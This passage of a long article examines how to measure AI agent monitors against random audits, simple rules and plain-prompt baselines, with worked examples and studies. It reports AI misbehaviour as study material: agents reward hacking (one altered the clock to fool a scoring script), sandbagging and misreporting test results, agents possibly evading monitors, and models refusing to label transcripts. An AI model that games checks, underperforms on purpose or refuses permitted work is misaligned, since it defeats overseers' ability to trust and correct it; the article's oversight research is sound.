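The probe's advantage depended on the review budget. At 10% review, the probe was still ahead in all six settings, but in two of them the lead could have been chance. At 20%, it had no clear lead on GSM8K with Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5. In those two settings, a probe would be worth paying for at a company that can review only 5% of its output, but might not be at one that can review 20%.

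In an earlier analysis, Gulati and Wunder set each method's threshold on training data so that the two would have equal precision. The match did not hold on the test data, where the methods operated at different points on their curves. They then selected the same number of answers with each method, which does not require knowing in advance which answers are wrong. Teams that compare monitors can have the same problem when they apply a threshold set on last month's traffic to this month's.

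#### Random selection at equal cost

A second experiment used the budget for extra computation instead of review. The model made five new attempts at each selected problem and took a majority vote. When Llama 3.1 did this for every GSM8K problem, its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 89.5%. The votes corrected 120 wrong answers and changed 28 correct answers to wrong ones.

Extra attempts help on average, so they would also help on problems chosen at random. Using them on a random 10% of problems would raise Llama's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. Using them on the 10% that the probe chose raised it by 2.2 points more than that. In a simple before-and-after test, the probe would appear to add about 2.9 points, even though nearly a quarter of that gain came from the extra computing alone. For Gemma 3, which had far fewer errors to repair, the probe beat random selection by 0.89 points.

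The probe beat the judge by 1.22 points for Llama 3.1, where the judge was weak, and tied with it for Gemma 3, where the judge was strong. A third selector, trained only on surface features such as an answer's length and number of digits, beat random selection by 1.21 points for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma. It achieved more than half of the probe's advantage over random selection without looking inside the model. Beating random selection therefore showed that the probe contained useful information, but not that the company needed it.

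#### How far the results apply

These experiments are good evidence that AUROC and performance at a fixed review budget can diverge, but weaker evidence that probes make good oversight monitors. The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes in mathematics, and Gulati and Wunder explicitly did not consider an adversary trying to manipulate the scores. The lowest error rate was 6.1%, which is 61 times the prevalence in the running example, and the share reviewed under the main budget was ten times the example's. The second experiment covered only two models, one dataset and one set of extra attempts per problem.

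The comparison also favored the probe, which learned from thousands of labeled answers while the judge used none. Gulati and Wunder say that a fairer test would train a classifier on the judge's score and other visible features. Labeled examples of rare misbehavior would be hard to collect, however. One of the GSM8K training sets contained 7,473 answers, but a random sample of that size from the running example would contain only about seven bad transcripts.

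A trained probe may perform worse when the work it monitors changes. In all six cases where Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The untrained judge had the higher AUROC in five of the six. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model and the maximum length of its answers, so the experiment could not isolate the cause. Even so, a company that changes its agents should measure the monitor again rather than rely on an old result.

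### Tied scores

All these calculations assume that the monitor ranks transcripts without ties, but many monitors don't. If a language model scores 100,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, there are only 11 possible scores, and the budget will usually run out in the middle of a large group of transcripts with the same score.

Suppose the company rounds the example monitor's scores in this way, and 200 transcripts score 10, of which 40 are bad, while 1,000 score 9, of which 30 are bad. Staff read all of the 10s and have 300 reviews left for the 9s. Because the 9s are tied, the order of the file could determine which 300 staff read, and they could find anywhere from 40 to 70 bad transcripts in total. A developer who tried several ways of sorting the file could choose the most flattering result.

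Gulati and Wunder handle this by breaking ties at random and reporting the expected result, which requires no actual random draws:

expected catches = bad transcripts above the tie + reviews left × (bad transcripts in the tie ÷ transcripts in the tie)

In this example, the expected number of catches is 40 + 300 × 30 ÷ 1,000, or 49. Expected recall at budget is 49% and expected lift is 98. In a single week, the random draw would usually give between 44 and 54 catches. Reviewers using the monitor's original scores caught 60, so rounding the scores loses an average of 11 catches a week on the same transcripts.

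Coarser scores can make the problem worse. If the top score covered 3,000 transcripts, 85 of them bad, staff could read only one in six and would find about 14. That is fewer than the simple rule's 20, even though the monitor's top group would contain 85% of the misbehavior. Pramod and colleagues call this kind of limit a saturation floor. When the floor is higher than the budget, no threshold produces few enough flags for staff to review them all. The company can still review a random sample of the top group, but it should report the result from that sample rather than the recall of the whole group.

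Tied scores can often be avoided by keeping information that the monitor already has. For the judges in the mathematics experiments, between 68% and 96% of scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but they still differed in later decimal places. At the 5% cutoff, no more than two answers had exactly the same score. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the probability with a plain YES or NO, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K fell from 0.873 to 0.582.

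A company could also break ties with a second signal, such as another run of the monitor or a simple rule. This may well work better than breaking them at random. But the tie-break then becomes part of the method, so the company should choose it before seeing the results and include its running cost in the comparison.

### Catch rates at a 5% false-positive rate

Published tests of monitors on agent transcripts often fix the false-positive rate instead of the number of reviews. For example, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), its dataset of 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. The monitor results come from the 2,690 runs that people reviewed, including 1,014 that they confirmed as harmless.

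The monitors were language models that read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. They were tested on reward hacking, which means exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a better score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

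*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the tests in October 2026 with two of the original models and three others, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The paper also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts under a prompt kept close to the original. A monitor that refuses catches nothing at any review budget, so a company should test for refusals before switching models.

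METR chose a 5% false positive rate because it produced roughly as many false alarms as its researchers could handle in a typical evaluation. The rate was itself a review budget, suited to METR's workload. Pramod and colleagues note that when misbehavior is rare, limiting false positives is nearly the same as limiting all flags, because almost every flag is a false alarm. A company with a different number of transcripts or reviewers therefore needs a different rate.

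The next table applies METR's 87% recall to the running example at several false-positive rates. Holding recall constant makes the lower rates look better than they should, since a stricter threshold would normally miss more. The last column assumes that staff read flags in random order.

| False-positive rate | Flags per week | Weeks needed to read them | Bad transcripts found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
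| 5% | 5,082 | 10.2 | 9 |
| 1% | 1,086 | 2.2 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 587 | 1.2 | 74 |
| 0.1% | 187 | 0.4 | 87 |

In the first row, even if the monitor caught every bad transcript at a 5% false-positive rate, staff would find only about ten a week instead of nine. The improvement in reward-hacking detection between the two sets of tests would therefore barely help a company in this position, unless the newer monitors also perform better at much stricter thresholds or rank the worst cases first. METR saw significant room for improvement where reviewers can tolerate very few false positives.

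Hall and Thompson concluded that the monitors were not a feasible way to catch nearly all bad behavior but looked extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Such estimates need care when misbehavior is rare. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag about 5.1% of the example's transcripts, 50 times the true prevalence. A company could subtract the expected false alarms, but if the real false-positive rate were 4.9% instead of 5%, its estimate would be off by 100 transcripts, which is the total number of bad ones.

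MALT's composition also limits how well its catch rates predict performance on live traffic. Only 103 runs showed unprompted reward hacking. Most sandbagging examples came from instructing a model to misbehave and then removing mentions of those instructions from its written reasoning. METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious and that real sandbagging might leave no trace in a transcript. It considers strong results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. MALT would also be a poor dataset for comparing a monitor with a keyword rule, because METR found some of the reward hacking by searching for keywords.

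Some failures were obvious. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster changed the clock so that the scoring script would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0. METR found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, so a miss of this kind usually puts a transcript at the bottom of the ranking, among many harmless ones. Even with a larger review budget, staff would reach it only after reading every transcript with a higher score.

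The number of harmless runs also makes it hard for a company to predict how a monitor would perform at its own review budget. In the running example, the monitor has to keep its false-positive rate at about 0.44% to fit 500 reviews. On MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, that rate corresponds to four or five false alarms. Two more or two fewer would change the forecast by about 200 transcripts a week, or 40% of what the staff can read.

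## The random audit as the minimum comparison

Lift compares a monitor with a random audit of the same size, so its meaning depends on what that audit would find. Suppose staff draw *n* transcripts out of *N*, giving each the same chance of selection. Each bad transcript then has a chance of *n* ÷ *N* of landing in the sample, so expected recall is simply the share of transcripts that staff review. With *K* bad transcripts in the pool:

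expected number found = *n* × *K* ÷ *N* = 500 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5

The number found in a given week follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a fixed pool without replacement. The chance of finding exactly *k* bad transcripts is:

P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain exactly *k* bad transcripts, and the bottom counts all possible samples. The running example gives these chances:

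| Bad transcripts found in 500 random reviews | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 or more | 1% |

The audit therefore finds at least one bad transcript in 39% of weeks. To have a 95% chance of finding one, staff would need to review about 2,950 transcripts, which is nearly six weeks of work for each week of output.

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) plans its samples with a simpler formula. If a share *v* of the population is in violation, the chance of finding at least one violation in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n* (FSIS, *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, 2020). The formula ignores that each draw shrinks the pool, so it gives about 2,995 reviews instead of 2,950. For a quick estimate, dividing 3 by the prevalence gives 3,000.

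Accountants use this kind of calculation in discovery sampling, which AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* recommends when an auditor expects errors or fraud to be very rare. The auditor decides what error rate would be unacceptable and draws a sample large enough that it would probably contain at least one error if the true rate were that high. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes the true rate is lower.

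A small sample with no errors proves little, however. According to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, an auditor who finds no errors in 500 items can conclude only that the error rate is probably no higher than 0.6%. In the running example, that could mean up to 600 bad transcripts, six times the real number.

### Using the average instead of one draw

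A comparison should use the expected 0.5 catches, not the result of a particular audit. Suppose the monitor performs equally well in two different weeks. If the audit finds two bad transcripts in the first week, a developer who used that result would report that the monitor is 30 times better than random. If the audit finds none in the second week, the ratio is undefined, and the developer could say that random review catches nothing.

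If every transcript in a test set has a label, anyone can calculate the expected result of a random audit without drawing a sample. On live traffic nobody knows *K*, so the company has to estimate it by pooling random reviews from many weeks. Over a year, weekly audits of 500 transcripts would find 26 bad ones on average, but the total would typically fall between 16 and 36. The company could therefore estimate the monitor's lift at anything from 87 to 195 when the true lift is 120.

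### Random scores as a check on the measure

Researchers can also use chance to test a measure before they trust it. If random scores do well, the measure is faulty.

Most papers on software that watches sensor readings for faults used a scoring method called point adjustment, according to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021). If a detector flagged any moment during a fault, the method counted every moment of the fault as detected, because one alert is enough for an operator to act. It still counted false alarms one moment at a time.

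Suppose that each fault lasts 500 moments, faults make up 5% of the record, and a detector flags 1% of moments at random. The chance that it misses all 500 moments of a fault is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With point adjustment, its recall is therefore about 99%, its precision 84% and its F1 score 0.91. Without the adjustment, its recall is 1%, its precision 5% and its F1 score about 0.02.

Kim and colleagues compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets. With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the datasets, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.97. Without it, random scores reached only 0.11 to 0.23 on those four datasets. Faults in the fifth dataset were much shorter, so random flags were less likely to hit them. Random scores still reached 0.80 there, and only three of the seven methods did better.

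A test of an agent monitor would have the same flaw if it counted catches by transcript but false alarms by action. A monitor that flagged 1% of actions at random would flag at least one action in about 63% of 100-action transcripts. The developer could then report 63% recall at a 1% false-positive rate for a monitor that does nothing useful.

Other researchers later proposed replacements for point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested 11 of them by counting how often a detector with no skill came within 10% of the best real detector's score. On the main benchmark of 250 data series, a single random attempt did this on at most 11% of series, whichever measure Lyu used.

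Random detectors rivaled the real ones much more often when Lyu kept the best of several attempts. On one measure, the best of three random attempts rivaled the real detectors on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. On measures based on the ROC curve, including AUROC, it took 9 to 11 attempts to rival them on a quarter of the series. On most measures based on precision, the share stayed at 14% or lower even with 41 attempts, because a random detector's precision stays close to the prevalence however often someone reruns it.

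Developers can make this mistake unintentionally by trying many prompts and reporting the best. Suppose a test set contains only five bad transcripts and a developer tries ten prompts, all no better than chance. The average AUROC would be 0.5, but the best of the ten would typically score about 0.7. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or disclosing the number of attempts.

Another safeguard is to build chance into the measure. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from research on clustering:

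adjusted score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (maximum score − expected random score)

A score of 0 means the monitor does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. For the example monitor's recall at budget, the formula gives (60% − 0.5%) ÷ (100% − 0.5%), or 59.8%, so the correction hardly matters. It would matter much more if staff could review half of all transcripts. Random review would then find 50 of the 100 bad ones, and a monitor that found 60 would have an adjusted score of only 20%.

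### How auditors get more from a random sample

A random audit can give some transcripts a higher chance of selection than others. Under *AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on sampling in audits of listed companies, every item that the auditor samples from should have some chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. Auditors should also examine every item too important to leave to sampling, such as one in which a single error could exceed the total error they are willing to tolerate.

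#### Stratified sampling

The PCAOB also lets auditors divide items into similar groups and sample each group separately. Suppose that 10,000 of the week's transcripts come from agents that can change live systems, and that these include 60 of the 100 bad transcripts. If staff spend half of their 500 reviews on this group and half on the other 90,000 transcripts, they will find about 1.6 bad transcripts on average (250 × 0.6% + 250 × 0.044%). That is about three times as many as a uniform random audit finds.

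The gain comes from reviewing a larger share of the riskier group. If staff reviewed the same share of each group, the average would fall back to 0.5.

#### Sampling by potential harm

Monetary unit sampling treats each dollar in the accounts as a separate unit. The auditor draws dollars at random and examines the invoices that contain them, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 invoice.

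Transcripts have no dollar value, but a company can rate how much harm each run could do, based on the agent's permissions, and sample transcripts in proportion to that rating. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts come from agents that could delete customer data, and the company gives each of these a rating of 100 and each of the others a rating of 1. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is bad in both groups, the high-harm group has 2 bad transcripts and the other group has 98.

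| | Uniform random audit | Audit weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews spent on the high-harm group | 10 | 336 |
| Bad transcripts found on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of potential harm found on average | 0.5% | 11.3% |

The last row shows the summed ratings of the bad transcripts that staff find, as a share of the total for all 100. Both audits find the same number of bad transcripts, but the weighted one finds over 20 times as much potential harm because it is much more likely to catch the two worst cases.

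This makes random review a much stronger baseline. A monitor that finds 60% of the bad transcripts in each group also finds 60% of the potential harm. Measured by potential harm found, its lead over random review falls from 120 times to about 5 times. The monitor should also be allowed to use the harm ratings, so that both methods have the same information.

The ratings are guesses, and a company should set them before it sees any results. An agent that gains unauthorized access might have a low rating and still do serious damage, which is a good reason to give every transcript some chance of being selected.

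Weighting also makes prevalence estimates less reliable. Each bad transcript from the low-harm group would stand for about 600 in the estimate, compared with 200 in a uniform audit. In this example, where the true number of bad transcripts is 100 a week, the standard deviation of the weekly estimate would rise from about 140 to about 240.

#### What sampling cannot fix

Reviewers may fail to recognize a problem in material they read, which the PCAOB includes under nonsampling risk. If staff recognized only 80% of the bad transcripts they read, the uniform audit would find 0.4 a week instead of 0.5. The monitor's catches would fall from 60 to 48, so its lift would stay the same as long as reviewers judged both sets equally well.

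A sample also cannot reveal what is missing from the pool. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor cannot find omitted entries by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, a company cannot find unlogged agent runs by sampling its transcripts, however many it reads.

### Evidence from workplace and tax inspections

Public agencies have compared random and targeted review on a scale that AI companies have not yet matched. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Each year, OSHA made a list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on a list, software randomly chose which ones it would visit.

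This lottery gave Johnson and colleagues a natural experiment. Their sample contained 6,977 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it had not. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

The researchers then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if OSHA had chosen workplaces differently. Inspecting those with the most past injuries would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the lottery did. Machine learning would have raised this to 2.1 times by predicting injuries, or 2.2 times by predicting how much an inspection would help. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post about the study, points out that the simple rule, based on the previous four years of injury rates, achieved most of the gain. Comparing machine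 learning only with the lottery would have made it look much more valuable than it was.

These gains may look small beside a monitor's lift of 120, partly because the lottery was a much harder baseline to beat than a uniform draw. Workplaces on OSHA's two lists averaged 12.8 and 7.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole. The study also measured injuries prevented rather than violations found. OSHA never tried the alternatives, so the gains are estimates from past data.

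Without the lottery, even those estimates would have been hard to trust. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve without any inspection, so a study of targeted inspections alone could easily have credited the inspectors with the improvement.

The tax study by Henderson and colleagues is a better test of weighted random sampling. Each method chose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 that the IRS had already audited, so the researchers could check every choice and every estimate. The table compares greedy selection with uniform sampling and with two versions of weighted sampling, which draws more heavily from riskier returns. The bias and spread columns describe the error in each method's estimate of average underpayment, as a percentage of the true figure.

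| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Spread (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Risk-weighted sampling, version 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Risk-weighted sampling, version 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Uniform random sampling | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

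Risk-weighted sampling found about 95% as much money as greedy selection, and the difference could be due to chance. The second version found $1 million less in exchange for somewhat steadier estimates.

The results also show why the value of catches matters as well as their number. Greedy selection found at least $200 in 63.5% of its audits, only 1.4 times the rate for uniform sampling, but it found 3.4 times as much money. Since nearly half of randomly chosen returns had a problem of at least $200, no method could have found more than about 2.1 times as many such returns as uniform sampling.

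These risk weights came from a model trained on earlier audits. A company that weighted its random audit by a similar model would in effect be comparing one monitor with another. The baseline should use information the company would have without any monitor, such as an agent's permissions.

### Whether beating chance is enough

One objection to using a random audit is that almost any sensible method can beat it when bad transcripts are rare. In the running example, human triage finds four times as many bad transcripts as the random audit, even though 498 of its 500 reviews find none.

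Kim and colleagues ran into the same problem. After showing that point adjustment was faulty, they compared the seven published methods with two crude detectors, without the adjustment. One used the size of the sensor readings as its score, and the other was an untrained neural network. Only one of the seven methods beat both detectors on more than one of the five datasets. They recommended these detectors as the new baseline because a method can easily beat random scores without having learned anything useful.

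Beating a random audit does not justify paying for a monitor, but the audit is still a useful minimum comparison because a monitor that cannot beat it should not be choosing what people review. *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (Chally and Jenish, 2026) found that a monitor with coarse scores caught less at a 2% budget than random auditing would.

A random audit also covers failures that nobody foresaw. Its expected recall is 0.5% for every kind of misbehavior, while a monitor's recall may be 60% for the kinds its developers had in mind and zero for the rest. Suppose a software update causes agents to misreport their test results in 1% of transcripts, and the monitor cannot detect this. A random audit of 500 transcripts has a 99% chance of including at least one case. Even if the company reserved only 50 reviews a week for random selection, it would have a 39% chance of drawing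 a case in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. (Random reviews of transcripts the monitor did not flag can also show how much it misses, as a later section explains.)

Random selection also has the advantage that nobody can predict it. A monitor selects transcripts by their content, so an agent or user who learned what it looks for could make bad work look harmless. In a uniform random audit, nothing in a transcript can change its chance of selection.

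OSHA faces a similar problem because it chooses workplaces using injury rates that employers report themselves. According to Johnson and colleagues, the agency also audited a random sample of these reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. Earlier audits found little misreporting, but that alone does not prove the threat of an audit kept employers honest. Under its current criteria, OSHA can also inspect workplaces that report injury rates far below the industry average or fail to report at all (Claims Journal, 2025). A company could likewise treat missing logs as a reason for review.

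How much a random audit deters people depends on how likely it is to catch them. If an employee misused an agent once a week, a uniform audit of 0.5% of transcripts would take an average of 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to select one of the bad runs. Someone who expected to change jobs before then might not worry much about the audit. In the audit weighted by harm, each transcript from an agent that could delete customer data has about a 17% chance of selection, so the average wait would be six weeks. It is less clear whether the prospect of review would change the behavior of an AI agent acting on its own.

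## Simple rules and cheaper monitors as baselines

Comparing a monitor with the simple rule, which finds 20 bad transcripts a week in the running example, often decides whether the monitor is worth its price. This comparison is easy to get wrong because the rule's performance depends on how much effort its writer puts in, and that person has often built the monitor too.

### Building a fair rule

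A fair comparison gives the rule the same chances as the monitor:

1. List cheap signals that the company already records. These could include the transcript's length, keywords in the agent's commands, the type of tool used, access to sensitive systems and failed tests.
2. Tune the rule on the same development data as the monitor, meaning the labeled transcripts on which developers try out prompts and thresholds. Try the signals alone and in simple combinations, and in both directions, since short transcripts could be riskier than long ones. Keep the version that finds the most bad transcripts at the planned review budget.
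3. Freeze the rule before anyone looks at the test data. This includes the order in which staff read transcripts that match it equally well.
4. Apply the rule and the monitor to the same test transcripts and spend the same review budget on each.

For example, the tuned rule might select transcripts in which an agent used live credentials and a test failed, with the longest first.

A company that doesn't tune the simple rule makes its monitor look better than it is. If sorting by length alone found only 5 bad transcripts, the monitor would seem 12 times as good as a simple rule, though it would be only 3 times as good as a tuned one.

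Tuning a simple rule on the test data has the opposite effect, making the monitor's lead look too small. Suppose a team tries 50 unrelated rules on the test week, each of which finds 10 of the 100 bad transcripts on average. The best of the 50 will typically find about 17 by luck. A monitor that finds 60 would then find about 3.5 times as many as the best rule. The same rule would probably find only 10 the following week, when the monitor would find 6 times as many.

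### Response length and false answers

Some of the best evidence on simple rules comes from research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared published hallucination detectors with rules based only on the length of an answer, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the detectors and all three rules.

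| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across ten answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own wording) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal activity varies across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in length of ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

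The best length rule for each model came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy, but the best rule for Llama was the worst method in the table for Mistral. A researcher who picked the rule after seeing each model's results would therefore overrate it.

Two of the rules also need ten answers to each question, so they save little compute over semantic entropy. Only the third, the length of a single answer, needs much less compute. It beat two of the five detectors in the comparison on Mistral and none on Llama.

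A rule can also work well on one kind of task and fail on another. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested AI systems that interpret chest X-rays. Answer length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, and adding three other signals to a length-only model raised its AUROC by just 0.015. On narrow, targeted questions, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance, because the answers were all short. A company whose agents do several kinds of work should check its rule on each kind.

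If length predicts errors, a detector that takes a lot of compute may measure little more than length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Comparing methods only on outputs of similar length is one way to check for this. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four equal groups by length and found that its detector beat a separate language-model judge in every group, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 against 0.894 to 0.968. The detector also did better on the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

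*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Even so, the performance of some detectors did not depend on length.

These results are a good reason to try length as a baseline, but they do not show how well it would work on agent transcripts. Errors were far more common in these results than in the running example, and AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the top of a ranking.

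### Sorting code by size

Software engineers have argued for years about simple rules for defect prediction, which ranks code for inspection by how likely it is to contain bugs. *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2016) reported that many rules that sort code changes by a single measure did better than the leading trained models. One of these rules put changes to the smallest files first. When there was only enough time to inspect 20% of all modified lines, this rule found 43% of the defective changes on average, compared with 31% for a leading trained model.

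*Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (Fu and Menzies, 2017) repeated the experiment on the same six open-source projects. About half of the 12 sorting rules found fewer defective changes than the best trained model, and nobody could have known which ones without the test labels. Fu and Menzies then used training data to choose one rule for each project before testing it. The chosen rules found 42% of defective changes, almost as many as the 43% found by the best rule in hindsight.

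The rule's weakness was its low precision. Only 19% of the changes it selected were defective, compared with 46% of those selected by a random forest, a type of trained model.

Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) showed in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* that the budget had favored the size rule. Most changes are small and a few are huge, so a budget counted in lines covers many more changes if they are small. Developers who followed the rule had to inspect 2.3 times as many changes as those who followed the trained model. They also met an average of 53 false alarms before the first defective change, compared with one for the model.

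Huang and colleagues then combined the two ideas. Their model first predicted which changes were defective, then ranked those changes by their likelihood of a defect relative to their size. It found 47% of defective changes, more than either method alone. Developers inspected about as many changes as with the original trained model.

A budget counted in transcripts can be unfair in the opposite direction. If the rule in the running example chose transcripts that took twice as long to read as the monitor's, staff could finish only 250 of them in the time it takes to read the monitor's 500. They would then find about 10 of the bad transcripts on the rule's list instead of 20, assuming those were spread evenly through it. A company can avoid this by timing reviews and giving each method the same number of review hours.

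Studies have continued to disagree about whether trained models beat simple rules. In *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised methods for effort-aware cross-project defect prediction*, Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) found trained models more promising than the size rule for practical use, given the limits on developers' time. But in *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared representative recent models with one simple, untrained baseline at equal inspection effort and found that most of the models were no better.

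Liu and colleagues also explained how a field can overestimate its progress. Researchers often have to rebuild an older model from its published description, and a small mistake can make the copy weaker than the original. A new model that beats the copy may not be better than the original. A company that rebuilds a rival's monitor should first check that its copy reproduces the rival's published results.

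### Rules that decide what a language model reads

A rule can also save money by choosing which actions a language model reads. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the October 2026 study that compared a full audit with a tuned gate, also tested the gate before tuning:

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
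| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

A comparison that included only the untuned gate would have made rules look useless. But the tuning also rewrote the auditing model's prompt, so the improvement is not due to the rules alone.

A language model did the tuning in five rounds. It looked at missed unsafe runs and false alarms, then proposed new rules and a new prompt. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

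score = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ original token cost)

The model was told not to copy details such as file names from the examples. The final version caught 95.0% of unsafe runs in the data used for tuning, 78.0% in a validation set and 72.8% in the test set, where all the tasks were new. Reporting the tuning figure would have overstated its performance on new tasks by about 22 percentage points.

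The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the crucial action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so it lacked the information a rule would need to identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditing model read the relevant actions but rated them too leniently. Better rules would therefore have fixed only some of the misses.

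Some of the catches are also doubtful. The model's provider refused some audit requests, apparently because of harmful content in the transcripts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a catch. Without these refusals, the tuned gate's catch rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%.

The cheaper, gated audit could still be better for a company with few reviewers. At these rates, the full audit would flag about 11,900 transcripts in the running example's week, and the gated audit about 6,000. Reviewers who read 500 randomly chosen flags would find about three bad transcripts with the full audit and six with the gated one. But the test set had only 68 safe runs, of which the full audit wrongly flagged eight and the gated audit four. In the validation set, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

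### A plain prompt as a baseline

Even a job that needs a language model may not need a specialized monitor. The obvious baseline is a general model given a short prompt to judge whether the material is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared this approach with five specialized safeguards on the BELLS benchmark. GPT-4 with a plain prompt had a detection rate of 86.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The highest-ranked specialized system, NVIDIA's NeMo, had rates of 79.5% and 18.9%.

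NeMo also ran on a general model, the older GPT-3.5, and lost to the stronger GPT-4 despite having a more sophisticated prompt. GPT-4 may have had some advantage because it had drafted the benchmark's labels, although people checked the labels for harmful prompts, and Mariaccia and colleagues kept separate data for testing GPT-4.

The successor benchmark gave a more mixed result. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems on three kinds of task:

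- **Harmful content.** The best specialized systems matched the best general models. On harmful requests, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% in 0.19 seconds per prompt, and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% in 0.72 seconds. Both had false-positive rates below 1%.
- **Jailbreaks, or prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards.** General models had higher median detection on three of four datasets. They also raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, with a median of 14.2% compared with 50.4%.
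- **Prompt injection, or instructions that an attacker inserts into a model's input.** The specialized detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%.

The last comparison was somewhat unfair to the general models because their prompt covered harm but not injection. A plain prompt can be short, but it should describe the misbehavior the monitor is meant to detect. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, as it is with an untuned rule.

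Test data can also favor a baseline by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. A modified Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. When Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A company that generates its own test cases should watch for this problem if the monitor or baseline comes from the same model family as the generator.

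Plain prompts also work better as models improve. A 2024 study of hallucination detection found that prompted language models did worse than trained detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a much smaller gap on realistic data, and suggested that stronger models and a carefully written prompt might explain the change. A monitor that beat a plain prompt a year ago should have to beat one again on a current model.

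### Smaller models and simpler methods

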